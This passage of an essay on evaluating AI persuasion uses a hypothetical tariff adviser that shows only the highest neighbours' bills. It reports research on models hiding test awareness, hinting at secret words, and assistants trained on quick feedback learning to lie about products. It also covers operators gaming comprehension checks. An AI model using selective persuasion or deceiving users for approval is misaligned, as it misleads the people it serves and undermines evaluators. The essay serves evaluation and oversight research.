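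These descriptions can include information missing from the model's output. The researchers found that the descriptions mentioned traits the model could infer from the conversation, such as a user's gender or occupation. The descriptions also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Both kinds of information would be valuable in an evaluation of persuasion. An AI adviser might choose its figures to suit a customer it infers is an anxious pensioner, or it might behave better because it suspects it is being evaluated.

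But the training rewards a good reconstruction, which isn't the same as a true description. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that under the standard training method, descriptions become more useful for predicting what a model will do but also contain more unsupported details. A household might read that the adviser "saw you as elderly and easily worried" when the tool had made up "easily worried". That error would be hurtful and would lower the approval rate for no good reason. Chen's alternative training method slows the increase in made-up details, but Chen doesn't claim that it eliminates them.

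Commercial advisers pose another problem, because an electricity company would probably retrain a general model for its own purposes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a reading tool built for the original model on twelve retrained copies, which had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The tool's descriptions stated the word at 14 to 27 percent of the positions in the text. That is impressive for a tool that wasn't built for those copies, and a word that keeps coming up would stand out. But most descriptions didn't contain the word, so an explainer who sampled only a few could easily miss it. Building a new tool for each copy would cost more than the audit.

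In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic is nevertheless putting more effort into such methods. The company's researchers worry that reading a model's answers and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. However, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) warns that explanations produced by turning activations into English can be incomplete or factually inaccurate.

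For now, an explainer should use a description of the adviser's activations as a reason to run an experiment. If the description suggests that the adviser picks higher bills for pensioners, evaluators can simulate the same conversation with customers aged 35 and 75 and compare the bills. The explanation can then report that comparison, which doesn't depend on the description being accurate.

Another approach needs fewer resources and no access to the adviser. Jaipersaud and colleagues ran transcripts through a small open model and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its activations. The probes could often locate the point at which someone gave in or refused, but one also wrongly labelled a polite "Have a nice day!" as a sign of persuasion. This method can help an explainer find the passages worth reading, but it can't reveal what the adviser was computing, because the activations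 come from a different model.

### Humans, a second model or two opponents

People are the obvious choice to write the explanations, but they are also the slowest. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about 167 hours to read all 1,000 tariff conversations. Two people reading the same random sample of 100 would need 33 hours in total, which is manageable. That sample would probably be enough for a general account of the method, but it wouldn't be enough to tell each household exactly what happened in its own conversation.

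Money is a bigger weakness of independent explanations than time. A consultancy that hopes the company will hire it again has a reason to write gently, while a consumer group that campaigns against hourly pricing has a reason to write harshly. If the company paid into a fund and the evaluators chose the explainer, the explainer would not be tempted to please the company, but the company would still control the records. If a record is missing, the explainer should say so plainly, for example, "The company did not tell us what it rewarded the adviser for."

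A second AI model could read every transcript alongside the bills and write 1,000 individual explanations for little more than the price of running it. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a more ambitious AI system that would learn from a large collection of experiments on another model and then answer questions about it. One example question is whether the model treats users differently once it infers something about their identity. This is a research plan from Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, so there are no results to judge it by yet.

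When one model is used to explain another, both may overlook the same things. Two models trained on similar text and similar human ratings may both rate a tactful omission as good customer service. The overlap is greatest in tools that read activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both halves of their tool as copies of the model under study, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that these copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude. A model from a different developer is safer, though nobody has measured how much safer for explaining persuasion. An AI explainer can also overcorrect, as when the second AI in the conspiracy experiments left people more sceptical than they were at the start.

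Evaluators could instead appoint two explainers, one to defend the adviser and one to attack it. Each has a motive to find what the other leaves out, and households at least see that reasonable people might disagree. But this takes twice the work and gives households twice as much to read. It also invites hostile framing. The attacker might write that the adviser "spied on your street", and the defender might write that critics "want you to overpay". Households could end up choosing the better writer. Worse, the defender could make a plain fact look like a matter of opinion by casting doubt on whether the low bills were really "hidden". If evaluators use opposing explainers at all, both should first sign the same list of facts and then argue only about what those facts mean.

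### A proposal for checking explainers against each other

One proposed check, which nobody has tested on explanations of persuasion, is to have two explainers work separately from the same records. Before writing anything for the households, each lists the facts that a reasonable person might want to know, such as "the adviser had all the bills in the street and showed the three highest". The evaluators compare the lists, check every fact against the records and put all the confirmed ones into the explanation, including those that only one explainer found.

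The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much both explainers missed. Suppose the first finds 12 facts, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second explainer has found two-thirds of the first one's facts. If she finds two-thirds of all the facts, her 10 imply a total of about 15. Together they have found 14, so perhaps one is missing. If only 4 facts were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30. The explainers would have found only 18 of them, so the evaluators should keep looking.

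This calculation assumes that the explainers find facts independently. Two copies of the same model would produce nearly identical lists and a reassuring estimate, even if both had missed the selective bills. Pairing a person with a model should help. Evaluators can also plant a known trick in some simulated conversations, such as never mentioning the cancellation fee, and see whether both explainers miss it. Neither check can find a technique that appears only in a record the company withheld.

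Two explainers who agree on the facts can still word them differently. Each could write a separate version, and the evaluators could send each version to 250 randomly chosen households. With samples of that size, a gap in approval of less than about 9 points could be due to chance. If 30 percent approve after one version and 60 percent after the other, the evaluators should publish both figures and find out which sentences people reacted to before anyone quotes an average.

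## Checking that people understood the explanation

Approval is informed only if the person understood what they were approving of. Even if both explainers get every fact right, a household may skim their text and think that the adviser compared its bill with the street's average. If it then approves, it is approving of an honest comparison that never took place, so its answer is no evidence of whether it would approve of the selective bills.

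### Four levels of understanding

It takes different types of question to check whether people in a household noticed the explanation, remember it, understand why the method works, and realize it was used on them. A person can do any of these without doing the next. For example, someone who understands the method perfectly can still think it was used only on other customers.

| Level | Type of question | Example |
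|---|---|---|
| Noticing the explanation | Yes or no | "Have you received an account of how the adviser persuaded people?" |
| Recalling it | Multiple choice | "Which neighbours' bills did the adviser show: typical ones, the highest ones or a random few?" |
| Understanding the technique | A new case | "A gym wants its €50 membership to look cheap. Which other gyms' prices would it show if it worked like the adviser?" |
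| Seeing that it applied to oneself | The person's own transcript | "Which bills did you see, and what would you have seen if the adviser had shown typical ones?" |

Research on informed consent suggests that people can recall facts far better than they understand them. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025) describes a quiz with eleven factual questions and one that required an inference. Participants got about 90 percent of the factual questions right, but only about 35 percent of participants got the inferential question right, whether they had watched a video or read a form. A single question is weak evidence, since it may have been badly worded. But the median score was 11 out of 12 in the video group and 10 in the written group, so a high total can hide a wrong answer to the one question that requires an inference. Evaluators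 of the tariff adviser should therefore require a correct answer about the hidden bills, whatever the household's total score.

The book experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* shows that people can see information and not apply it to their own case. After the shopping task, the researchers asked participants whether the system had been biased and, if so, towards which books. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. The average was 17.9 percent with the persuasive chatbot and only 35.1 percent when shoppers had also received a warning and seen "Sponsored" labels on the sponsored books. The researchers suspect that many shoppers didn't connect the labels with bias in the chatbot. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion isn't bias.

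People can recognize that a technique was used on them without admitting that it worked. Evaluators can check a household's answer about which bills it saw, but not its answer about what changed its mind, because nobody knows the correct answer.

### How often people understand

People often fail even simple checks. Michaelsen reports that in several nudge studies, around half of participants or fewer answered easy multiple-choice questions correctly. In two experiments in the review, about a third of participants noticed that an option had been preselected, and the figure rose to only almost 60 percent when a disclosure pointed it out. Results vary, though. One study excluded only 17 percent of participants on three checks combined, and in another, 71 percent of students noticed a preselected option that nobody had disclosed.

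Michaelsen points out that poor comprehension could explain why disclosing a nudge so rarely changes what people choose. It could also keep disclosure from changing approval. If approval was about 80 percent for all four versions of the tariff explanation, households might not mind the hidden bills, or they might not have read far enough to learn about them.

Testing people's understanding is more reliable than asking them whether they understood, though asking is easier. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, gave 275 Romanian adults a consent text for an imaginary medical procedure. On average, participants rated their own understanding at 4.22 out of 5 and got 6.81 of 8 questions right, but the correlation between the two was only 0.35. People who were willing to sign the form scored no better than people who refused or were unsure. This was a convenience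 sample with nothing at stake, but it suggests that willingness to sign doesn't indicate understanding. In *Broad consent in the emergency department* (2025), 95.1 percent of patients said they had understood what they agreed to. For each part of the consent, however, between 9.8 and 16.4 percent of patients gave an account that didn't match the record, mostly because they left out something they had agreed to.

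### Debriefings that fail and one that works

The best evidence on how to help people take in an explanation comes from research on misinformation. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, tested whether a standard debriefing undoes the effect of false claims that researchers showed participants.

The researchers first repeated two earlier experiments, on COVID-19 and on elections, with 1,827 people. Two groups saw misinformation, one answering questions before the debriefing and the other after it. A third group saw only harmless content. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher than in the third group before the debriefing and still 8.4 points higher after it. The debriefing clearly didn't remove the whole effect. It may have reduced it a little, but the 5.9-point difference was not statistically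 significant. The election misinformation had no measurable effect on the full sample. It did affect Republicans, and the debriefing failed to remove that effect on several measures.

In another experiment, with 1,739 people, standard debriefings worked more consistently on myths that people don't feel strongly about, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. For political claims, Clayton and colleagues tried debriefing people earlier, right after the main questions. This helped Democrats but not the sample as a whole.

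Two later experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, combined early timing with two other changes. Participants read a detailed fact-check of the claim they had seen, and then had to click a button confirming a statement that included the words "I affirm that I know I was exposed to false information". This debriefing made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, a very large effect. The standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

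Clayton and colleagues measured whether people stopped believing something false, not whether they understood or approved of how someone had misled them. A household that saw three true bills has no false figure to unlearn. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because the statement people affirmed contained the right answer. Those who had read about the origins of COVID-19, for example, affirmed that "There is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab". Some may have just repeated this when asked what they believed, and the researchers leave open whether the change was sincere or lasting. They also tested the fact-check and the affirmation only together.

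Evaluators should copy the detailed, specific fact-check, which probably did more to inform people than the button. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues also support detailed correction. In their second study, the corrective debriefing lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below its starting level.

A confirmation box by itself shows very little about whether people understood an explanation. In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, Miketta and Friese (2024) had 85 students play a virtual ball game with what they thought were two other students. A computer controlled both players, and it stopped passing the ball to some participants after two throws. The debriefing revealed this, and every participant confirmed a sentence that began "I fully understand that the 'other participants' were the computer running a script", as they had to do to continue. Yet among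 students who rated their mood after the debriefing, the excluded ones still felt worse than the included ones (average positive mood 2.08 against 2.46). The gap was only slightly larger among students who rated their mood before the debriefing, and a second experiment with 92 students gave similar results.

This doesn't prove that the students misunderstood. They may have known that a computer had left them out and still felt hurt, and earlier research suggests that the game can upset people even when they know this in advance. But a box that everyone must tick to continue doesn't show who understood. The result also suggests that understanding a trick doesn't necessarily remove its emotional effect, so a household could pass a proper check and still feel warmly towards an adviser that charmed it.

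### Quizzes with correction and explaining back

A quiz can teach as well as test if people learn which answers they got wrong. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to improve consent to research. Only three were quizzes with feedback, and only one of these produced a significant improvement. In that trial, which involved 100 older volunteers, people who repeated the quiz up to three times if they made a mistake scored 89 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others. The other two quizzes raised scores from 57 percent to 67 or 68 percent, but with 24 and 32 participants, gains of that size could easily be due to chance. There is therefore too little evidence to conclude that quizzes with feedback don't help. The 89 percent may also overstate understanding, since people who take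 the same quiz three times may simply learn the answers.

Trials with surgical patients are more encouraging. Kesänen and colleagues (2016) gave people awaiting spinal surgery a knowledge test and a corrected copy of their answers, and then a nurse discussed the results with them by telephone. On admission to hospital, they got 21.6 of 27 questions right on average, compared with 15.4 for patients who had only the usual preparation. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the test rather than the nurse's attention.

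Doctors can also ask patients to explain the procedure in their own words and then correct any mistakes, a method called teach-back. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (2022) cites a systematic review in which interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work better. But the gains can be small. When Fink and colleagues (2010) added a step of this kind for 575 surgical patients, average scores were 71.4 percent, compared with 68.2 percent without it.

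Evaluators could ask a household, "In your own words, how did the adviser choose which bills to show you?" Smith and colleagues asked their participants a similar open question, "what do you think the AI assistant was trying to achieve", before revealing the hidden aim, to see whether people had worked it out for themselves. In an approval-based evaluation, the question would come after the explanation and be about the method. An open question is much harder to answer by luck than a multiple-choice one, but someone has to mark the answers, preferably without knowing whether the household approved.

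A language model could help write the questions. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from the consent forms of cancer trials. The questions agreed with human annotations more than 85 percent of the time, but GPT-4 made errors when it went beyond the source text. A person should therefore check every question and answer against the records, and the operator's own model shouldn't write them.

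### Households that fail the check

Suppose 1,000 persuaded households read the full explanation and 600 pass the comprehension check. Of those 600, 360 (60 percent) approve of the method. Of the 400 that fail, 360 (90 percent) approve. The overall approval rate is 72 percent, but half of the households that approve didn't understand what they were approving of. The informed approval rate, which counts only households that passed, is 60 percent.

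Even 60 percent may be too high, because some households pass the check by luck. If the check is one question with four possible answers, and households that don't understand the explanation guess at random, about 467 of the 1,000 understood it and another 133 guessed correctly. If those 133 approve at the same 90 percent rate as the households that failed, they account for about 120 of the 360 approvals among households that passed. That leaves about 240 approvals among the 467 that understood, or 51 percent.

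This correction is rough because people don't guess at random. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that three separate checks are enough to estimate the share of people who actually took something in, without knowing in advance how error-prone each check is. The main condition is that, among people with the same true understanding and background characteristics, mistakes on one check are unrelated to mistakes on the others. Three rewordings of the same question about high bills would probably violate this condition, since whatever misled someone on one would mislead them on the others.

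The informed rate could also be too low. A customer who distrusts energy companies may pick "the highest ones" without reading the explanation, while a loyal customer may read it and refuse to believe it. Too many suspicious people and too few trusting ones would then pass the check. Dropping the 400 who failed and treating 60 percent as the whole group's approval rate assumes that those 400 would have approved at the same rate if they had understood. True informed approval could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of them would have approved, to 76 percent, if all of them would have.

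Teaching these households again narrows that range. Suppose they read a clearer explanation, 300 of the 400 pass a different set of questions, and 150 of those 300 approve. Informed approval is then 510 out of 900, or 57 percent. The informed views of only 100 households remain unknown, so informed approval among all 1,000 must lie between 51 and 61 percent.

| Treatment of the 400 households | Result | Main weakness |
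|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 60% of 600 approve | The 600 may not be typical |
| Teach them again | 57% of 900 approve | The second explanation may influence the answer |
| Report both rates | 72% of all households and 60% of those that passed | Nobody learns what the 400 would think if they understood |

Evaluators should explain the material again to households that fail the check, and publish all the figures, including how many still fail. The second explanation is another chance to influence people, and a household may take it as a hint that it gave the wrong verdict. Nishimura and colleagues also point out that in most trials of quizzes with feedback, only the people who failed took a second test, so the trials weren't true randomised comparisons. Evaluators could also give the second explanation to a random share of the households that passed. If their approval changes too, hearing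 the explanation twice has an effect of its own.

Simplifying the second explanation could remove the fact that matters. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study of liver surgery in which a language model's edits made consent documents easier to read, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower. Adding a video may not improve understanding either. In the trial reported in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026), 86.4 percent of participants got at least five of seven questions right, and people who saw a video as well as the text did no better than people who only read.

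No study appears to have reported approval of a persuasion method separately for people who passed and people who failed a comprehension check, so all these approval rates are invented.

### Comparison groups that face different questions

Excluding people does even more damage when evaluators compare groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike, but dropping people who fail a later check can make them differ. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows that this common practice can lead to serious bias, and recommends examining what can be learned from the data without dropping anyone.

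Suppose the selective adviser and the honest adviser each persuade 1,000 households. In each group, 500 are careful readers, of whom 50 percent approve, and 500 are hasty readers, of whom 90 percent approve, so approval is 70 percent for both advisers. To pass the comprehension check, households persuaded by the selective adviser must say which bills it left out, and only the careful readers can. Households persuaded by the honest adviser must say whether it showed typical bills, and all of them pass. After excluding the households that fail, approval is 50 percent for the selective adviser and 70 percent for the honest one, a gap caused entirely by the difference between the checks.

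Michaelsen warns about this kind of asymmetry, noting that researchers can't question a control group about a disclosure it never saw. A general attention check, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, avoids the problem because both groups can take the same one. Clayton and colleagues used two such checks before showing anyone misinformation and excluded the people who failed. This is much safer because nothing in the experiment could yet have affected who failed. But these checks only remove inattentive people, and an attentive household can still misunderstand the explanation.

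Onlookers can answer the same questions about recall and technique as persuaded households, but not the question about a household's own transcript. Evaluators comparing the two groups should therefore exclude that question from the pass mark and report its answers separately.

### Gaming the check

An operator that writes the check can make it so easy that nearly everyone passes. Most people would probably pass if asked "Was the adviser an AI system?", because nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew this without any disclosure. Some also remembered a label they had never seen, so asking people whether they noticed a disclosure can give false passes too. Evaluators can detect both problems by putting the questions to some persuaded households that haven't yet read the explanation. If 85 percent of them pass, a pass is little evidence that someone understood the explanation.

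Coaching is harder to spot. The company could print the answers in bold, allow unlimited attempts, or train the adviser to mention during the sale that it "always uses real bills from the top of the range". Households would then recognise the right answer without seeing what is wrong with the method. Evaluators should draw the questions at random from a larger set that the company never sees, and include new cases like the gym. They should also record the first attempt, so that they can tell a household that passed on its fifth try from one that understood straight away.

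An operator could also benefit from a check that most people fail. Suppose that after a plain explanation, 900 of 1,000 households pass and 405 of them approve, an informed rate of 45 percent. The operator then rewrites the explanation to say that the adviser "benchmarked projected expenditure against an upper-tail subset of local comparators". Only 300 households now pass, and 210 of them approve. Many of them are people who work with prices and see nothing unusual in the practice. The informed rate has risen to 70 percent although the adviser hasn't changed, because most of the people who would have objected now fail the check and are left out of the rate.

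Publishing the pass rate next to the informed rate exposes this, since a fall in the pass rate from 90 to 30 percent is hard to explain away. Evaluators could also set a minimum pass rate in advance, perhaps 80 percent after one round of re-teaching, and withhold the informed rate if the pass rate is lower. The exact minimum is a matter of judgement, but if most households can't follow an explanation, the explainer should rewrite it and test it on new households.

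## How long to wait before asking

Households that pass the comprehension check may answer the approval question differently depending on when they are asked. The instruction "wait a month" is ambiguous. Evaluators could wait a month before explaining the selective bills, wait a month between the explanation and the question, or ask the question only after the household has paid for a month on the new tariff.

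### Three separate waits

| Wait | What can change meanwhile | In the tariff example |
|---|---|---|
| From persuasion to explanation | The persuasion fades, but people act on it and get used to their decision | The household switches, tells its friends and buys a timer for the washing machine before it learns of the hidden bills |
| From explanation to question | First reactions cool, and people think the method over or forget it | Fury about the hidden bills on Monday is a shrug by Friday |
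| From decision to known results | People learn how the decision turned out for them | The February bill is €140 instead of €110 |

These waits can easily overlap. If evaluators explain the method in October and ask for approval in March, each household has had five months to forget the explanation and also knows what it spent over the winter. If approval is low, evaluators can't tell whether people came to dislike the method after thinking it over or were reacting to an expensive February. Evaluators should set each wait separately and publish all three with the approval rate.

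### Explaining the method before or after a decision

Most of the evidence on when to explain comes from studies of nudges. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked university alumni and newspaper readers to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states which medical treatments someone wants if they become too ill to say. It covered five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. The researchers had already ticked the answers that prolong life on some forms and the answers that put comfort first on others. They told some participants about the ticked answers before they filled in the form and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

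| Share of answers that chose comfort | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told before: first form | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Told before: blank form | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 points |
| Told after: first form | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Told after: blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Among people who learned of the default afterwards, about two-thirds of the gap remained when they filled in the blank form. By then they knew that other participants' forms had the opposite answers ticked, so they had no reason to read the ticks as medical advice. They also had an easy chance to change their minds. Loewenstein and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that policymakers can disclose a default without losing much of its effect. It is less reassuring for evaluators, because a household that keeps its tariff after reading about the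 hidden bills may still be acting on the original influence. The participants were highly educated, the directive was hypothetical, and nobody asked them what they thought of the ticked boxes.

*Downstream consequences of disclosing defaults* (2021) did measure people's opinions. In two experiments, defaults steered participants towards choices that helped others and had real consequences. As Michaelsen's review describes, people thought worse of whoever had designed the choice only if they learned about the default afterwards. Disclosing the default didn't weaken it, and neither early nor late disclosure affected a later choice made without a nudge, so a company that tracked only its customers' behaviour would have missed the damage to its reputation.

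An operator could therefore get a better verdict by explaining earlier. That might be a real improvement, because a household that knows in advance that the adviser picks the highest bills can ask about the others. But an adviser that gives a warning is a different adviser, so if ordinary customers will get no warning, the households in the evaluation shouldn't get one either. An early explanation also may not win approval. It made Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants less accepting of the campaign, probably because a concealed aim is more objectionable than a ticked box.

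None of these experiments compares an explanation after an hour with one after a month. Milgram's questionnaire can't supply the missing evidence, because his participants received his defence of the experiment with it. Even without an experiment, a short wait seems better to me in one respect, because the household can still go back to its old tariff before it loses any money. The argument for a longer wait is that the persuasion might wear off.

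### How long AI persuasion lasts

Most of the effect of political persuasion by AI fades within months, but some remains. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with language models that argued for a political position. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up 2,782 people after 5 to 10 months, most of them after close to 10. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

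About 14 percent of the AI's original effect remained after ten months. If people lost the same share of the effect every month, practically nothing would have been left by then, so it seems that most of the fading happens early and a small remainder lasts. The two studies used different models and issues, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that evaluators gain much more from the first month of waiting than from the second or third.

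Fading also matters when comparing tests. The open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues had about ten times the effect of their covert chatbot, but they measured it immediately. If it faded like the GPT-4o conversations, it would have only about four times the covert chatbot's effect after a month. Many experiments can't show whether effects fade. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, for instance, measured beliefs only right after the conversation and lists their persistence as a question for later research.

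Some effects of AI conversations show no sign of fading over two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people talked with a chatbot that tried to shift their moral judgements and with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot moved their judgements further in the intended direction than the neutral one did, by 0.107 on the study's index at first and 0.128 two weeks later. The sample is too small for the increase to mean much, but the effect did not appear to decline. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), with 400 participants, found an effect of 0.187 on its humility scale both immediately after the dialogue and 14 days later. Humility is a general trait, though, rather than an opinion that participants were persuaded to adopt.

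Evaluators therefore can't assume that a month is long enough, but they can check by asking each household again whether it thinks the hourly tariff is cheaper. If that belief has returned to its level before the sale and the household still approves of the method, the approval is less likely to be a result of fresh persuasion. Even then, the household is still on the tariff, because the contract stays in force after the belief fades.

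### A shift that disappeared by the next task

A conversation can also briefly change the values people use to judge it. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text.

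People who had talked with a model shifted towards personal interests, mainly their own success and status, and away from social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, compared with the group that only read. After the third dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 and were no longer significant.

If something similar happens in a sales conversation, a household that answers immediately might care more about its own savings and less about fair dealing than it would an hour later. Rahman and colleagues didn't test that, and the new dilemma, rather than the few minutes that had passed, may have ended the shift. Still, evaluators can easily guard against such an effect by putting an unrelated task or a night's sleep between the conversation and the question.

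People's ratings of the models wouldn't have revealed the shift. Seven ratings, including likeability, trust and reply quality, together explained only 7.5 percent of the variation in the shift, which was not statistically significant.

### Approval on the spot

The largest body of evidence on immediate approval comes from ordinary chatbot use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They used language models to find conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, the chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion that their family is spying on them, or write every message the user sends to a romantic partner.

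Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

The approval figures come from a separate set of 563,612 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, in which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8 percent of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds.

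The pattern partly reversed when the conversation showed signs that the harm had happened. Users gave positive ratings much less often than average when they seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. Some had sent a message the AI drafted, then came back to write things like "it wasn't me". But users who had taken on false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave positive ratings more often than average.

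This reversal is weaker evidence for waiting than it looks, because some of it is built into the method. Sharma and colleagues identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, which helps explain why those conversations got poor ratings. The higher ratings for potentially disempowering conversations may also be partly due to timing. The share of positive ratings rose from about 73 percent in December 2024 to about 84 percent in October 2025, and such conversations became more common over the same period. Comparing them with the average for all months could produce a gap of up to about four points even if users had no preference for them. Users also chose whether to give a rating, and those who did were rating a whole conversation without knowing what a better one would have been like.

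Evaluators can learn the most from the users with false beliefs, who had lived with the consequences and were still content because they hadn't recognised that anything was wrong. A household that never learns what its neighbours pay could be equally content with €110 a month for years, so waiting for results can't replace the explanation.

Training on quick approval is also unlikely to solve the problem by itself. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training in place of human raters. For each of 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, they used the model to select the best of up to 32 candidates. The selected replies were about as disempowering as ones picked at random, even though the model had been trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

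### Foresight value and hindsight value

Approval given before the results are known is partly a prediction. A household that says in October that it is glad it switched is guessing how the switch will turn out in February, based mostly on what the adviser has just told it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts this problem in mathematical form.

They start from the user's utility, which is what the user actually gets out of everything that happens after the conversation. It is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the benefit at one step and γ is a discount that gives later steps less weight. They then define two ways of estimating it:

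- Foresight value is the utility the user expects, averaged over what the user believes about the world after the conversation.
- Hindsight value is the expected utility according to a separate model of the world, whose beliefs don't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none on sale has it. Buying a suitable television at the best price scores 1, buying an unsuitable one scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. The chatbot falsely claims that one model has 8K, and the shopper is 95 percent sure it does. The foresight value of buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. The hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot had told the truth, the shopper would have bought nothing and both values would be 0. The lie therefore ranks above the truth when feedback is based on foresight and below it when feedback is based on hindsight.

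Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customers who gave feedback. Some assistants received feedback immediately after the simulated purchase, while others received "hindsight" feedback, given after the customer found out whether the product met its needs. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' true utility fell below zero. One assistant learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when they didn't. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility both rose.

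### The experiment with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of these assistants on 200 people, in ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained on hindsight:

1. Participants saw a list of products with some features hidden and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution.
2. They could ask the assistant about that feature or the price, and got replies that it had generated in advance.
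3. They decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.
4. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. People who had bought nothing received no further information.
5. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers counted returns as regret.

| Assistant trained on | Rating at once | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret |
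|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the two assistants, with a slight preference for the one whose customers mostly wanted their money back. People's immediate ratings were significantly correlated with how well they had actually done for the more honest assistant, which was trained on hindsight, but not for the misleading one. An evaluator doesn't know in advance which kind of assistant it has, so it can't assume that immediate approval is informative.

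The experiment is good evidence that learning the result changes people's verdicts, but it provides little evidence about the effect of time, because participants gave their second rating in the same session. The products were also imaginary, so returning one involved no trouble or expense, whereas real customers might keep a disappointing television.

More importantly for an approval-based evaluation, participants rated their satisfaction without ever reading an account of how the assistant had persuaded them. They hardly needed one, because they discovered the lie when they learned that the television lacked 8K. The electricity adviser didn't lie, so a household could pay exactly the €110 that the adviser estimated and still not know that it had hidden the fact that neighbours pay €100.

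### Lucky and unlucky results

The cost of an hourly tariff depends on the weather and the price of gas, whereas whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't change. People tend to judge a decision by its outcome even when that outcome was largely luck, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. They may judge the method that led to the decision the same way.

Suppose 50 percent of households approve of the selective bills before their first bill arrives. That figure might rise to 65 percent after a mild winter or fall to 30 percent after a harsh one, although the adviser did the same thing both times. The honest adviser's customers go through the same winter, so they can serve as a comparison. If their approval drops from 85 to 65 percent in the harsh winter, the 20-point fall in both groups probably comes from the weather. The 35-point gap between the advisers is then a better measure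 of what people think of the method than either approval rate alone.

But results depend partly on the method as well as on luck. An adviser that hides the low bills will persuade some households that should have stayed put. The retired couple who are home all day would have paid too much in almost any winter. If they judge the method more harshly when they find this out, they have learned something relevant about it. Discarding every judgement made after the results would remove the effect of luck, but it would also lose this evidence.

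Evaluators could keep the evidence and remove most of the luck by borrowing Liang and colleagues' idea of simulated hindsight. They could use a household's meter readings to work out what it would have paid on each tariff in each of the past five winters. Without having to wait for spring, the couple would see that they lose in all five, and the nurse with the electric car would see that she gains in all five. The calculation must not rely on anything the adviser said, and the company shouldn't do it. As far as I can tell, nobody has used simulated results this way to evaluate persuasion.

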